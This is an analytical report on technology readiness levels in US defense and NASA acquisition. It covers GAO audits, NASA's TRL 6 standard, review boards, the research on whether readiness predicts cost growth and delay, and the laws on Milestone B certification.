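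The 2025 finding that none of seven former programs was ready for production or fielding is the most troubling because those programs had already ended. It suggests that programs on this pathway that start with immature technology are unlikely to produce a usable weapon by the time they end. It can't show how much better the seven would have done with mature technology, because GAO selected them for having immature technology at the start.

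### GAO's recommendation and the department's response

In July 2026, GAO recommended changing the policies for all programs that combine several technologies and are meant to deliver quickly. Such programs would have to start with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed.

The wording doesn't settle the old dispute, because it refers to technologies "considered mature" without giving a level. The department could write TRL 6 into its policy and say that it had done what GAO asked. That policy would still exclude the programs that started at TRL 3, 4 or 5.

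The department had begun to move in this direction before GAO published the recommendation. Its November 2025 Acquisition Transformation Strategy called for middle tier programs to use technology maturation plans and lists of critical technologies for guidance and oversight. This would help with programs like the XM30. The strategy also suggested that readiness assessments for rapid prototyping could look only at integration, or how well the parts work together. That makes sense if engineers have already proved each part, but otherwise the assessment could miss the weakest component.

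It is unclear whether the department has changed the middle tier instruction since July. It often agrees to recommendations well before it acts on them. In June 2025, GAO listed 79 priority recommendations for the department, which had carried out 17 of them by GAO's next review. The recommendations range from accounting to test facilities, so the figure is only a rough guide to how soon this one might take effect.

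### The case for proceeding

Military planners can't always wait for a technology to mature. Scanlon reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued the department should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to the troops who need them. Troops can die when a weapon arrives late, and a readiness assessment doesn't measure that risk.

A simple calculation shows when going ahead could be the faster choice. Suppose a program can wait *w* months for a technology to mature, or start now and face a probability *p* that the technology fails and forces *r* months of redesign. Starting now is faster on average if:

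p × r < w

If waiting for a technology to mature takes 12 months and a redesign would take 24, starting now is faster on average when the chance of failure is below 50 percent. A program that depends on one technology with a 20 percent chance of failure would therefore do better to start now. With five such technologies, the chance that at least one will fail is 67 percent, so the program would do better to wait. This calculation ignores money, and a TRL does not give the chance of failure or the length of a redesign. Officials who defend a decision to proceed should be able to estimate both.

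Another argument for proceeding with immature technologies is that technologies mature through prototyping. A technology cannot reach TRL 7 until somebody builds a prototype, so requiring TRL 7 for entry into a prototyping program can look circular.

GAO says engineers should build and test prototypes of individual technologies in separate projects that don't promise to field a weapon in five years. The middle tier program would then combine the proven technologies in a prototype of the whole system. This resolves the circularity in principle, but the separate projects need money and managers. GAO acknowledges that the department's costliest middle tier programs have no other way to mature technologies enough to add them quickly to a larger program. In January 2026, the department told its chief technology officer to reorganize its innovation offices, partly to address this. If the department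 bans immature technologies from the pathway before those offices can take over the work, some useful development may stop.

Counting only fielded weapons can also make prototyping look worse than it is. The Navy ended its middle tier effort on the Hypersonic Air-Launched Offensive Anti-Surface weapon, a ship-attack missile, earlier than planned and without delivering a capability. GAO counted it as having produced nothing usable. But ending a program early can be a good result if continuing would have meant spending far more on a weapon that would not have worked or that the Navy could not afford. This argument is weaker for programs that run for the full five years and then continue on another pathway.

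The harm from waiting is easiest to see in the war against small drones. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering*, an opinion article by a former leader of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, criticizes the use of $400,000 Stinger missiles against drones that cost a few hundred dollars. Cheaper interceptors have already succeeded in Ukraine, but the Army has no quick way to buy them. This delay comes from slow purchasing of technology that works, so the example supports a faster route for mature technology, which is what GAO wants the middle tier pathway to be.

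A department that accepts more technical risk at the start also needs good testing later, while problems can still be fixed. Scanlon reported that the Pentagon's weapons testing office oversees only 15 of the roughly 110 middle tier efforts. After staff cuts, auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and how likely they are to survive an attack. A program can therefore start with an immature technology and finish without an independent test of whether the technology matured.

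## NASA's record: maturity at preliminary design review and the boards that check it

The Defense Department lets middle tier programs start with technologies at any readiness level, but NASA expects most of its large projects to bring every critical technology to TRL 6 by the preliminary design review. In 2010, GAO began publishing a count of the projects that do so, which makes NASA's record easier to follow over time than the Defense Department's.

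### The TRL 6 rule

A NASA project begins with formulation, when engineers define the requirements, develop the technologies and work out a preliminary design. The preliminary design review comes near the end of this period. Formulation ends at a decision point, where senior officials commit to a cost and a launch date. NASA must report to Congress if the development cost later seems likely to exceed that commitment by 15 percent, or if a milestone seems likely to slip by six months. If the expected cost overrun is above 30 percent, the project can't continue for long unless Congress reauthorizes it.

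An immature technology at the review therefore puts both the design and the commitment in doubt. According to GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* for 2023, a project with a critical technology below TRL 6 lacks a solid technical basis for its design, and officials may approve a design that is less likely to remain stable.

GAO makes an exception to its TRL 7 standard for spacecraft, so spacecraft can reach full development with weaker evidence than other systems, although they are also the hardest to fix later. Officials in NASA's aeronautics directorate told GAO that they can accept more risk because a pilot can land a faulty aircraft and engineers can repair it. Engineers can rarely recover and repair a spacecraft after launch.

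Fixing a fault on the ground can be expensive too. The Psyche asteroid mission missed its fall 2022 launch window because of incomplete flight software and testing problems. The next launch date was 14 months later than planned, and development costs rose $131.9 million above the original commitment. In 2020, after overruns on several of its largest missions, NASA's science directorate recommended that they mature their critical technologies even before the preliminary design review.

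NASA doesn't apply the rule to technology demonstrations, which exist to prove something new. Its space technology directorate plans for these projects to start at TRL 5, reach at least TRL 6 during development, and finish at TRL 7 if the demonstration succeeds.

### GAO's yearly count

The counts up to 2020 come from GAO's *NASA* (2020). The later ones come from the 2022 and 2023 editions of GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* and from its *NASA* (2024). A project met the standard only if all its technologies had reached TRL 6 by preliminary design review. The last column leaves out technology demonstrations, which GAO included in some years.

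| Report year | Projects that met the standard | Share | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 of 14 | 29% | 29% |
| 2011 | 6 of 16 | 38% | 38% |
| 2012 | 6 of 16 | 38% | 38% |
| 2013 | 8 of 13 | 62% | 62% |
| 2014 | 10 of 16 | 63% | 63% |
| 2015 | 10 of 13 | 77% | 77% |
| 2016 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 82% |
| 2017 | 12 of 15 | 80% | 80% |
| 2018 | 12 of 17 | 71% | 80% |
| 2019 | 10 of 16 | 63% | 71% |
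| 2020 | 12 of 17 | 71% | 80% |
| 2021 | Most projects | – | – |
| 2022 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 85% |
| 2023 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 82% |
| 2024 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 82% |

NASA's record on technology maturity at preliminary design review improved greatly between 2010 and 2016 and has stayed roughly level since. Much of the apparent decline after 2017 came from two technology demonstrations that GAO added to the count in 2018, a laser communications payload and a satellite-servicing spacecraft. NASA thought they didn't belong in the count. GAO replied that both projects intended to mature their technologies before launch, so they faced the same risks as any other project that fell short. GAO dropped demonstrations from the count in 2023, which explains the rise from 73 to 82 percent that year.

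Only 11 projects are counted, so one project changes the share by nine percentage points. The yearly results also overlap, because GAO keeps using a project's maturity at its preliminary design review until the project leaves the portfolio. The same two projects fell short in 2023 and 2024. One was the Roman Space Telescope, whose last critical technology, out of nine, matured more than two years after the review. The other was the Power and Propulsion Element, part of a planned space station in lunar orbit called Gateway.

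GAO changed how projects report critical technologies, so it compares the counts since 2021 only with one another. The earlier counts included projects that had only "heritage" technologies, which have already worked in operation. For example, Psyche and Europa Clipper, a mission to one of Jupiter's moons, both counted as successes in 2020, although neither reported a critical technology.

The latest count in the table is from 2024 because technology maturity is not among the stated objectives of GAO's *NASA* (2025) or *NASA* (2026). Both focus on cost and schedule, and the 2026 edition also examines staff cuts.

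### Why the share rose

NASA's major projects in development reported an average of 4.5 critical technologies in 2010 and 2.1 in 2020. GAO thought the drop might mean that projects were taking less technical risk by relying on fewer new technologies. But it also found that NASA's way of identifying critical technologies was subjective, so projects may have been listing fewer without taking less risk.

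Either way, a shorter list makes the standard easier to meet. Suppose each critical technology has the same chance of reaching TRL 6 in time, independently of the others. A chance of 76 percent roughly reproduces the 2010 result for a list of average length, and the same chance can then be applied to the shorter lists of 2020:

0.76^4.5 ≈ 0.29

0.76^2.1 ≈ 0.56

On these assumptions, shorter lists alone would have raised the share from 29 to 56 percent, about half of the actual rise to 80 percent (excluding demonstrations). The other half suggests that NASA also became better at maturing technologies before the review, although a change in the kinds of missions could have contributed. The estimate is rough because it treats every project as average and ignores heritage technologies.

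The length of the lists also depends on GAO's definition. In 2021, GAO adopted the definition in its 2020 guide, and the average rose from 2.1 to 3.9. The new definition probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because three projects, including Roman, also joined the development portfolio that year, according to GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* for 2021.

### Projects that report no critical technologies

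Under the current method, GAO leaves out any project that reports no critical technologies. It excluded eight projects for this reason in 2022, six in 2023 and four in 2024.

These exclusions could make NASA's record look either worse or better than it is. If the eight projects excluded in 2022 had no new technology, they had no immature technology either, and counting them as successes would raise the share meeting the standard from 11 of 15 to 19 of 23, or 83 percent. If each had overlooked an immature technology, only 11 of 23, or 48 percent, would have met the standard. For 2024 the same calculation gives a range of 60 to 87 percent. The low figures are worst cases that assume every excluded project made this mistake, which is unlikely.

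Projects differ in what they choose to list as critical technologies. The Interstellar Mapping and Acceleration Probe (IMAP) reported none, yet officials told GAO that most of its ten instruments would need some updating, and that developing, testing and integrating them was one of the project's main challenges. NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids, listed its infrared sensors as critical even though the technology had flown on earlier missions. The only difference officials mentioned was that each sensor assembly would use four detectors instead of two.

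IMAP might have listed several instruments as critical technologies if it had applied NEO Surveyor's standard. It listed none, and it launched in September 2025, three months ahead of its committed date and below its planned development cost. That doesn't prove the empty list was correct, but it gives no sign that the project missed a serious technical problem. Psyche also reported no critical technologies and had far more trouble, but GAO attributed that trouble to software and testing.

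Leaving an immature technology off the list helps a project here too, because GAO doesn't test projects with empty lists. GAO publishes the number of projects it excluded, but readers would need each project's reasons to judge whether the exclusions were justified.

### The Human Landing System

GAO's counts for 2022 through 2024 leave out the lander that will carry astronauts to the surface of the Moon. NASA has committed to a cost of about $4.9 billion for the first version, the Human Landing System Initial Capability.

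In 2022, the project gave GAO information about its critical technologies too late for auditors to verify all of it. In 2023 and 2024, GAO reported that the project did not receive such information from its contractor. Officials said they had other ways to follow the contractor's work, such as the interim design review they held between the preliminary and critical design reviews.

An interim review may well examine new technologies closely, but without a list of them and a readiness level for each, auditors can't compare the lander with NASA's other projects or check whether it met the agency's standard. This problem differs from an inflated rating because an independent expert has no rating to challenge.

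In July 2026, GAO reported that setbacks in testing and in settling how the lander would connect with other systems had delayed two important demonstrations, a propellant transfer and an uncrewed mission, by more than a year. The delays had not yet pushed the project past its committed completion date of February 2028. GAO did not blame them on the missing readiness levels. Ratings could have shown earlier which technologies had the least evidence behind them, though they wouldn't have made the tests succeed.

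### The Gateway thruster

The Power and Propulsion Element is a spacecraft that was meant to supply Gateway with electricity and keep it in orbit. At its preliminary design review in November 2021, all nine of its critical technologies were at TRL 4 or 5, below TRL 6. The most important was a powerful electric thruster, which a separate NASA project called Solar Electric Propulsion was developing.

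NASA had come to depend on this thruster by deciding to launch the Power and Propulsion Element together with Gateway's living quarters. The combined spacecraft was so heavy that only the new propulsion system could move it as planned. In May 2021, GAO recommended that NASA assess the risk and consider whether to relax the requirements or change the schedule. NASA agreed to do the assessment and concluded that it had no backup.

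By January 2024, seven of the nine technologies were at TRL 6. The thruster also needed a life test of about three and a half years to show that it would last long enough. The Solar Electric Propulsion project originally expected to finish in December 2024. It later moved the date to January 2029, and by 2026 it expected to miss that date too.

The 2021 rating correctly identified the thruster as a risk, and the thruster ran late. But the project blamed the late start of the life test on changes to the contract and requirements, a lapse in government funding, and hardware that did not meet specifications. The changes and the funding lapse could have delayed a mature technology too.

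In March 2026, NASA announced that it would pause Gateway, citing hardware and schedule problems as well as a new plan for a Moon base. One of the hardware problems was corrosion in the living quarters, which threatened the launch date. The living quarters had met NASA's standard, with all six critical technologies at TRL 6 by the preliminary design review. The part of the station that missed the standard also had serious problems.

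### Technologies added after the review

The link between new technology and later trouble is clearer for OSAM-1, the satellite-servicing spacecraft that GAO had added to its count. OSAM-1 was meant to refuel a satellite in orbit. It held its preliminary design review in 2017 with some critical technologies still immature, which NASA allows for demonstrations. NASA then added a robotic system for assembling structures in space. GAO left the robot's technologies out of its count because they were not yet part of the project at the review.

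OSAM-1 went over budget and fell behind schedule several times. GAO attributed this partly to difficulty developing new technologies, along with changes in scope, the COVID-19 pandemic and the quality of suppliers' work. In March 2024, NASA announced it was canceling the project. An independent review had concluded that the mission's goal no longer seemed valuable enough to justify the remaining cost and slow progress.

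GAO did not say which technologies caused the difficulties or how much they added to the cost, so the robot may not have been responsible. Even so, OSAM-1 shows a weakness in the standard. It applies only at preliminary design review, so a technology added later can't change whether the project met it. GAO's advice to select critical technologies again when the design changes would address this if someone also checked their maturity.

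### How Standing Review Boards work

GAO bases its counts on maturity ratings that the projects assign to their own technologies and report in a questionnaire. GAO looks for changes from earlier answers and reviews project documents, but it relies on the projects' judgments. Within NASA, the main independent check on those judgments is the Standing Review Board, a group of experts from inside and outside the agency that follows a project through its major reviews.

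The board examines the project's technical approach, its risks, and its progress against the planned cost and schedule. It reports its findings and recommendations to the project and to the senior officials who convened it. At the preliminary design review, NASA uses the board's assessment to help set a realistic cost and launch date. A senior official, not the board, decides whether the project proceeds.

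NASA created a central office for independent assessments in 1996. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, it replaced several overlapping review teams with a single board for each project. In 2015, it closed the central office and gave responsibility for the boards to its centers and its mission directorates, the divisions that run the projects.

NASA defended that change in an April 2020 letter to GAO, saying the directorates would take more responsibility for independent assessment, which would improve their missions and make managers more accountable. The argument has some merit, because a directorate suffers when its missions fail and so has a reason to want honest advice. But a directorate also wants its missions approved, and after 2015 it controlled the boards that could recommend against them.

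### The 2025 audit

Ten years after the change, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined the results in *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025). Auditors selected 30 programs and projects and checked whether the boards had carried out nine of the main steps in NASA's handbook on time. They also surveyed board members and project managers.

The auditors found significant deficiencies. Documents were missing, and boards had completed some important steps late or not at all. The auditors blamed a lack of independent oversight since 2015. They said putting the directorates in control had left a gap in agency-level oversight and might have created a conflict of interest.

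NASA had tried to fill part of that gap in 2022 by appointing a Chief Program Management Officer, who maintains the handbook and supports the directorates. The officer had a team of six and no separate budget, and was not responsible for carrying out the reviews. The auditors said the position had influence but no actual authority.

NASA OIG said the deficiencies could leave decision makers with poorer information and eventually lead to delays, cost overruns and "underestimated technical readiness". Read literally, the last phrase means boards might judge technologies to be less mature than they are. That would be a surprising cause of overruns, because auditors usually associate overruns with technologies that are less mature than officials believed. The auditors did not explain the phrase, but they may have meant that boards could misjudge readiness or underestimate technical risk.

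The auditors warned of a risk, since a missed step makes an error more likely to go unnoticed, but their test of nine procedural steps can't show that a board misjudged a particular technology. They also chose the 30 programs and projects by judgment instead of at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the deficiencies are across NASA.

GAO's yearly count did not clearly decline after 2015, at least when demonstrations are excluded, but this is only weak evidence that the boards still work well. Projects report their own ratings, so less careful boards might leave the count unchanged, or even raise it by accepting more generous ratings.

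The survey found problems that could directly affect a board's judgment. Responses suggested that members needed to get project data sooner and to have more freedom to express their opinions without undue influence. Nearly half of the respondents said some positions were especially hard to fill, including those for experts in cost, budgets and schedules. This was partly because NASA preferred to use its own employees.

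The auditors also found gaps in how NASA prevented conflicts of interest, including missing guidance in the handbook and poorly kept records. Years earlier, in its 2020 letter to GAO, NASA had acknowledged that its centers might be applying the conflict rules differently and said it was updating the handbook to make them consistent.

The inspector general made 12 recommendations, including giving the Chief Program Management Officer a larger oversight role, verifying that directorates review conflicts of interest, reconsidering the preference for NASA employees, and training board members for their roles. NASA agreed fully with some and partly with others. The inspector general accepted NASA's plans but will close the recommendations only after verifying that NASA has carried them out.

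Staff cuts may make the boards harder to fill. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total, according to GAO. The agency announced in February 2026 that it would start hiring again, but the president's latest budget request would cut its funding by more than 20 percent. If NASA continues to prefer its own employees for the boards, it will have to choose from a smaller group, many of whom its projects also need.

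## Whether readiness levels predict cost growth and delay

GAO counts the NASA projects that reach TRL 6 on time because it expects them to have less trouble later. It opposed starting full development of the Joint Strike Fighter because it expected immature technologies to cause problems. Rating technologies correctly would matter much less if immature ones did not lead to overruns and delays.

The research generally supports a link between low readiness ratings and delay, but the evidence on cost is mixed. None of the studies described here shows how much time a particular program would save by waiting for its technologies to mature.

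### GAO's 1999 study

The argument goes back to GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). The auditors examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programs and four from the carmaker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. They asked the managers of each technology to rate how ready it had been when it entered the product or program. For four products, they could compare the ratings with later changes in cost and schedule.

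| Product | Technologies and their TRLs at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine and rotor, 5; infrared sensor, helmet display and integrated avionics, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | Acoustic sensor, 2; infrared seeker, warhead, motion sensor and data processors, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cell array, 6 | None | None |
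| Ford's Jaguar | Adaptive cruise control and voice controls, 8 | None | None |

Every technology in the two trouble-free products had a higher rating than any in the two troubled ones. But four products is a small sample. If maturity made no difference, the two products with the lowest ratings would be the two troubled ones one time in six by chance.

GAO's choice of cases also makes the pattern less surprising. It picked companies known for developing advanced products quickly, so a company that matured its technologies and still ran late was unlikely to appear. It picked some weapon programs that had run into problems and some that hadn't. In the table, both trouble-free products are commercial and both troubled ones are military, so other differences between these companies and the Army could also explain the results.

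The other three weapon programs would have allowed a fairer comparison, but they had not been in development long enough to be included in the table. The Virginia-class submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, both with fairly mature technologies, had stayed within 15 percent of their cost and schedule estimates. The Airborne Laser was still having difficulty with its main technologies, which were much less mature. This fits GAO's argument, but the auditors had examined only two of the submarine's technologies and declined to predict how the others would turn out.

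The Defense Department also usually started a weapon program several years before the point that companies treat as the start of product development. Hughes put off developing its satellite for more than ten years while the solar cells matured, and Ford worked on voice controls for over a decade before assigning them to a car. Those years don't count as delay, because the product schedules had not begun, but the Army's schedules included much of the same kind of work.

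GAO argues that a delay costs less if it comes before a company hires a large engineering force. Industry experts estimated that solving a problem before product development saves ten times as much as solving it afterward. This is a good reason to mature technology first, but it means that "no slippage" doesn't show that a product reached customers sooner.

The department calculated that an 11-year development program typically grew in cost by 30 percent. The costs of Comanche and the submunition grew by about three times that percentage.

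Finally, the managers gave their ratings in hindsight. A manager who knows that a sensor ran years late may remember it as less mature than it seemed at the time, which would make the link between immaturity and delay look stronger than it was.

GAO reprinted the table in its 2020 guide and called TRLs "reliable indicators" of a technology's maturity and eventual success, but four products are too few to support such a broad claim.

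### Comanche and the Brilliant submunition

The histories of individual technologies are more informative than the totals. When the Comanche program began, the helicopter's integrated avionics and infrared sensor were both at TRL 3. The avionics were meant to replace separate radios and navigation equipment with modules that shared a processor, and the sensor would help the pilot see at night and in bad weather. According to GAO, the Army's inflexible requirements ruled out older equipment. About ten years later, neither technology had advanced past TRL 5.

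The engine and rotor started at TRL 5, had fewer problems, and did not contribute significantly to the program's overruns. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the study, because all these technologies had the same customer and went through the same budget cuts. But a helicopter engine may simply be easier to develop than a new kind of avionics, and the engine and rotor did little harm even though TRL 5 is below GAO's standard for maturity.

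In a note to the table, the auditors warned that immature technology was one of many reasons for Comanche's growth. The Army had also changed the program's scope, funding and pace to make it affordable. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1999), a separate report on the helicopter, criticized a plan that overlapped stages of development and moved up the decision to start full development. It also recommended that the department evaluate the effects of changed requirements and growing weight. Immature technologies therefore account for only part of the program's 101 percent cost growth, and the size of that part is unknown.

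The Brilliant anti-armor submunition was a small guided weapon that located tanks and other vehicles by their sound. Its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies when the program began, and the Army did not build a prototype of the sensor until more than six years later, after full development had started. The main technologies had not gone through the Army's research organizations, so the program manager had to accept them with little information about their readiness.

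Program officials attributed the overruns at least partly to unknowns about the new technologies, and GAO called the technologies a main contributor. The causal link is clearer here than for Comanche because the weapon could not work without the sensor. The officials had some interest in blaming the technology instead of their own management.

### Delays in spacecraft programs

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, studied a larger group of 28 NASA programs. For each program, they compared the first estimate of its length with how long it actually took:

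slippage = (final duration − initial estimate) / initial estimate × 100

A program planned for 50 months that took 60 would have slipped by 20 percent. The researchers grouped the programs by TRL at the start, averaged the slippage in each group, and fitted a curve to the averages.

| TRL at program start | Average slippage | Slippage on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
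| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The curve is:

expected slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

Each additional level reduces the expected slippage by about 43 percent, but in the actual averages most of the improvement comes between TRL 5 and TRL 6, and almost none between 6 and 7. Dubos and colleagues took their results as support for GAO's advice to keep technologies below TRL 6 or 7 out of spacecraft programs. The averages give a good reason to require TRL 6, but little support for GAO in its dispute with the Defense Department over requiring TRL 7. With about six programs at each level, one unusual program could change this pattern.

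The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation among the five averages (R² = 0.94). It is much less informative about individual programs, since at least one program at every level, even TRL 4, finished almost on schedule. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that those programs had probably started with generous schedules, but they had no data to check this.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate for individual programs. They fitted a second curve to the worst slippage at each level, which falls from about 209 percent at TRL 4 to 21 percent at TRL 8, and they took a quarter of the range as the standard deviation. If each level had the same number of programs, the variance between the level averages would be about 718 (in squared percentage points) and the average variance within the levels about 802:

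718 / (718 + 802) ≈ 0.47

TRL would then account for about half of the variation among individual programs. The true share may be lower, because estimating the spread as a quarter of the range tends to understate it with only six programs per group. A factor that explains even a third of the variation in delay is worth knowing, but much of the variation would still come from other causes, such as the system's complexity or the manager's experience.

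Dubos and colleagues proposed using the results to set schedule margins. If slippage at each level follows a normal distribution, a program needs a margin of 43 percent at TRL 6, or about 132 percent at TRL 4, to have an 80 percent chance of finishing in time. A five-year project would have to plan for a little over seven years at TRL 6 and more than eleven and a half at TRL 4. The researchers chose the normal distribution for illustration because they had too few programs to find the real one. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) later examined their assertions about distributions and schedule risk.

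The study's single level for each spacecraft is also open to question. The researchers averaged the TRLs of the spacecraft's components, weighted by cost, and rounded down. But TRLs are ordinal. They rank technologies without measuring the distance between them, so an average has no clear meaning.

An average can also hide a weak component. A spacecraft with all its technologies at TRL 6 gets the same score as one with half its cost in technologies at TRL 8 and half in technologies at TRL 4. Dubos and colleagues argued that inexpensive components are unlikely to delay the schedule, so they preferred a weighted average to the lowest rating. That is doubtful, since a spacecraft can't launch without a valve it needs, however cheap the valve is. In later work, Dubos and Saleh treated a spacecraft as a portfolio of instruments and examined how differences between their TRLs affect the delivery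 date.

### Cost and delay in defense programs

GAO's annual assessments of weapon programs cover many more military cases than its 1999 study, but they include few good examples of programs following its advice. In March 2008, GAO reported that none of 72 programs it had assessed had met its standards for mature technology, stable design and mature production at the right points, so it could not compare programs that followed all of its advice with the rest. More recently, GAO reported that nine programs that had entered the middle tier pathway since 2018 with multiple immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them. That finding concerns maturity and includes no cost comparison.

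Independent researchers have used GAO's data to look for a link between readiness levels and cost growth or delay. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters*, began with 128 programs and removed ships and programs with too little data, which left 54. They chose 32 of these at random, eight each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint programs. The 32 included the Joint Strike Fighter and the NPOESS weather satellites. Seventeen were still in progress, so their final cost and schedule were unknown.

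Katz and colleagues grouped the programs by technology maturity at the start and fitted the same kind of curve as Dubos and colleagues. The R² was 0.988 for delay up to the design review and 0.991 for growth in unit cost. Katz and colleagues described these results as preliminary and planned to add more programs and an error analysis.

Later research did not find the same link with cost. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found that meeting GAO's standard for technology maturity affected schedule change during full development but not cost change. Meeting GAO's standard for design maturity, which depends on the share of engineering drawings ready for release, could reduce both. In his dissertation on the same subject, Katz also tested DoD's maturity guidance and found a lack of evidence that it affected cost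 or schedule.

The change between 2012 and 2015 shows why a very high R² for group averages deserves suspicion. Averaging removes most of the differences between programs, and a curve with two parameters can pass close to a handful of points even if the individual programs are widely scattered.

The 2015 results show no effect on cost, but costs vary so much that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The department's standard may show no effect because most programs reach TRL 6 to get approval, which would leave few programs below the standard to compare with the rest. Design maturity may predict outcomes better partly because auditors measure it later, when less of the program remains uncertain.

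Many things besides technology affect the cost of a weapon. McCurley (2012), in a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, quoted a finding that exceeding a program's cost limits was most strongly related to the program's size, changes in the quantity ordered, and changes in cost estimates. Quantity matters because a program divides its development cost among the weapons it buys. If the government spends $10 billion on development and cuts its order from 1,000 aircraft to 500, each aircraft's share rises from $10 million to $20 million, even if every technology is at TRL 9.

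Walan's dissertation found a more favorable result on cost. It combined each defense program's existing TRLs into a single "System Maturity Level," which was a statistically significant predictor of cost risk. Both results can be right, because a measure that combines all the ratings keeps information that a pass-or-fail standard discards. But statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Before relying on such a formula, officials would want to test whether it predicts costs for programs that weren't used to design it.

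### Ambitious programs

An ambitious program is likely to need new technologies, which have low TRLs, and also to have complicated software, uncertain requirements and inexperienced suppliers. Any of these could delay it. Future Combat Systems, for example, combined immature technologies with changing requirements.

Ambition could produce the whole pattern on its own. Imagine 100 ambitious programs that overrun by an average of 40 percent and 100 routine ones that overrun by 10 percent, whatever their TRLs. Eighty of the ambitious programs and 20 of the routine ones start with immature technologies. The average overruns would be:

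immature: (80 × 40 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 34 percent

mature: (20 × 40 + 80 × 10) / 100 = 16 percent

An auditor would see a difference of 18 percentage points, although maturing the technologies first would have saved nothing.

Immaturity probably causes some cost growth and delay. The submunition's officials could describe the work that the acoustic sensor required, and an engineer can't finish a design around a component whose size is unknown. But the figures from GAO and from Dubos and colleagues don't separate the effect of immaturity from the effect of ambition. A low TRL can therefore be a useful warning even when raising it would fix only part of the problem.

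### How overstated ratings hide a real link

Errors in the ratings can instead make a real link look weaker. In another invented group, 100 programs have truly mature technologies and 100 do not. The mature programs overrun by an average of 10 percent and the immature ones by 50 percent, so the true difference is 40 percentage points.

Now let 40 of the immature programs report that they are mature. If those 40 are typical, the group that reports maturity has an average overrun of:

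(100 × 10 + 40 × 50) / 140 ≈ 21 percent

The 60 programs that admit immaturity still overrun by an average of 50 percent, so the difference shrinks to about 29 points. It shrinks further if the programs in the worst condition have the strongest reasons to exaggerate. If the 40 that exaggerate overrun by 65 percent and the other 60 by 40 percent, the programs reported as mature average about 26 percent and those reported as immature average 40 percent, a difference of only 14 points. A researcher with a small sample might find no significant effect.

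Leaving an immature technology off the list has the same result, because the program then appears among the mature ones. Studies that use program offices' own ratings may therefore underestimate how much maturity matters, and such errors could partly explain Katz's finding on cost. Estimating how much they explain would require independent ratings of the same technologies.

If every program exaggerated its readiness by one level, the link between readiness and delay would look just as strong, but officials would use it to make the wrong forecasts. In the spacecraft study, programs at TRL 6 slipped by an average of 20 percent and programs at TRL 5 by 57 percent. A manager who reported TRL 6 for technology that was really at TRL 5 would plan for a 20 percent delay but should expect one of about 57 percent.

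### Using a rating as a forecast

The evidence is strong enough for an official who oversees many programs to expect more delay from those that start at TRL 4 or 5 than from those that start at TRL 6 or above. The official can't use it to predict which of the low-rated programs will be late, because a rating doesn't record how generous the schedule and budget are or whether the whole product depends on the technology. Defense Department users of TRLs told GAO in 1999 that a generous schedule and budget can make a lower level acceptable, and that a higher level may be necessary if the whole product depends on the technology.

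Forecasting cost requires even more information from other sources, such as the planned quantity and an independent estimate. A high rating also does not guarantee that a technology will be affordable. Ford rejected a TRL 8 night vision system for the Jaguar because it did not meet the cost target.

An assessment also identifies specific gaps, such as missing performance data, which are often more useful to know than the rating itself. The Army could not have predicted the length of Comanche's delay from a rating of TRL 3 for its avionics. But a note that nobody had yet run all the modules together within the helicopter's size and weight limits would have identified the problem that the contractor was still trying to solve ten years later.

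## Guides and laws written in response

Congress and the agencies responded to the early failures by writing rules. Most govern how a team selects and rates technologies and who checks its work, but few require anyone to act on a low rating.

### The Defense Department's deskbooks

The department's May 2005 deskbook, a manual for assessors, addressed which technologies count as critical, a question that had divided officials and auditors over the Crusader howitzer. According to GAO, one appendix listed questions for program managers to ask, with separate sets for aircraft, ground vehicles, missiles, ships, business software and manufacturing.

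The July 2009 edition included separate level definitions for software. Before then, program managers were often unsure what they needed to demonstrate at each level, partly because programmers may start work much later than hardware engineers.

The department issued new guidance in April 2011. The Navy's Columbia team later drew on a memorandum from the same year when it left technologies off its list.

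The military services generally conducted the assessments themselves, as the Navy did for the mid-band jammer in 2014 and 2015. The department's research and engineering office then reviewed the work, as federal law required at the time.

### The legal condition for Milestone B

In January 2006, Congress required the official in charge of Milestone B to certify a list of conditions before approving a major program, including that the program's technology had worked in a relevant environment. The law did not assign anyone to check that claim, so the official could certify it on the word of the program office.

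The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of May 2009 closed that gap by requiring the official to base the finding on an independent review by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, who worked outside the program. The act also required the budget documents of any program that received a waiver to state "prominently and clearly" that the program had not met all the conditions. It followed a decade of GAO reports on programs that had started with immature technologies, including the March 2008 report on Future Combat Systems.

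Congress has changed the reviewer several times since. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code give the sequence.

| From | Reviewer of technology maturity named in the Milestone B section |
|---|---|
| January 2006 | None |
| May 2009 | Director of Defense Research and Engineering |
| January 2011 | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
| January 2013 | The same assistant secretary, in consultation with a senior testing official |
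| December 2016 | No named official; a technical risk assessment under a separate section |
| December 2024 | None |

The services also gained more power to approve their own programs. If a program reached Milestone A (an earlier decision point) after October 1, 2016, the acquisition executive of the service running it normally approves it. Before that change, an official elsewhere in the Pentagon was more likely to question a service's optimism.

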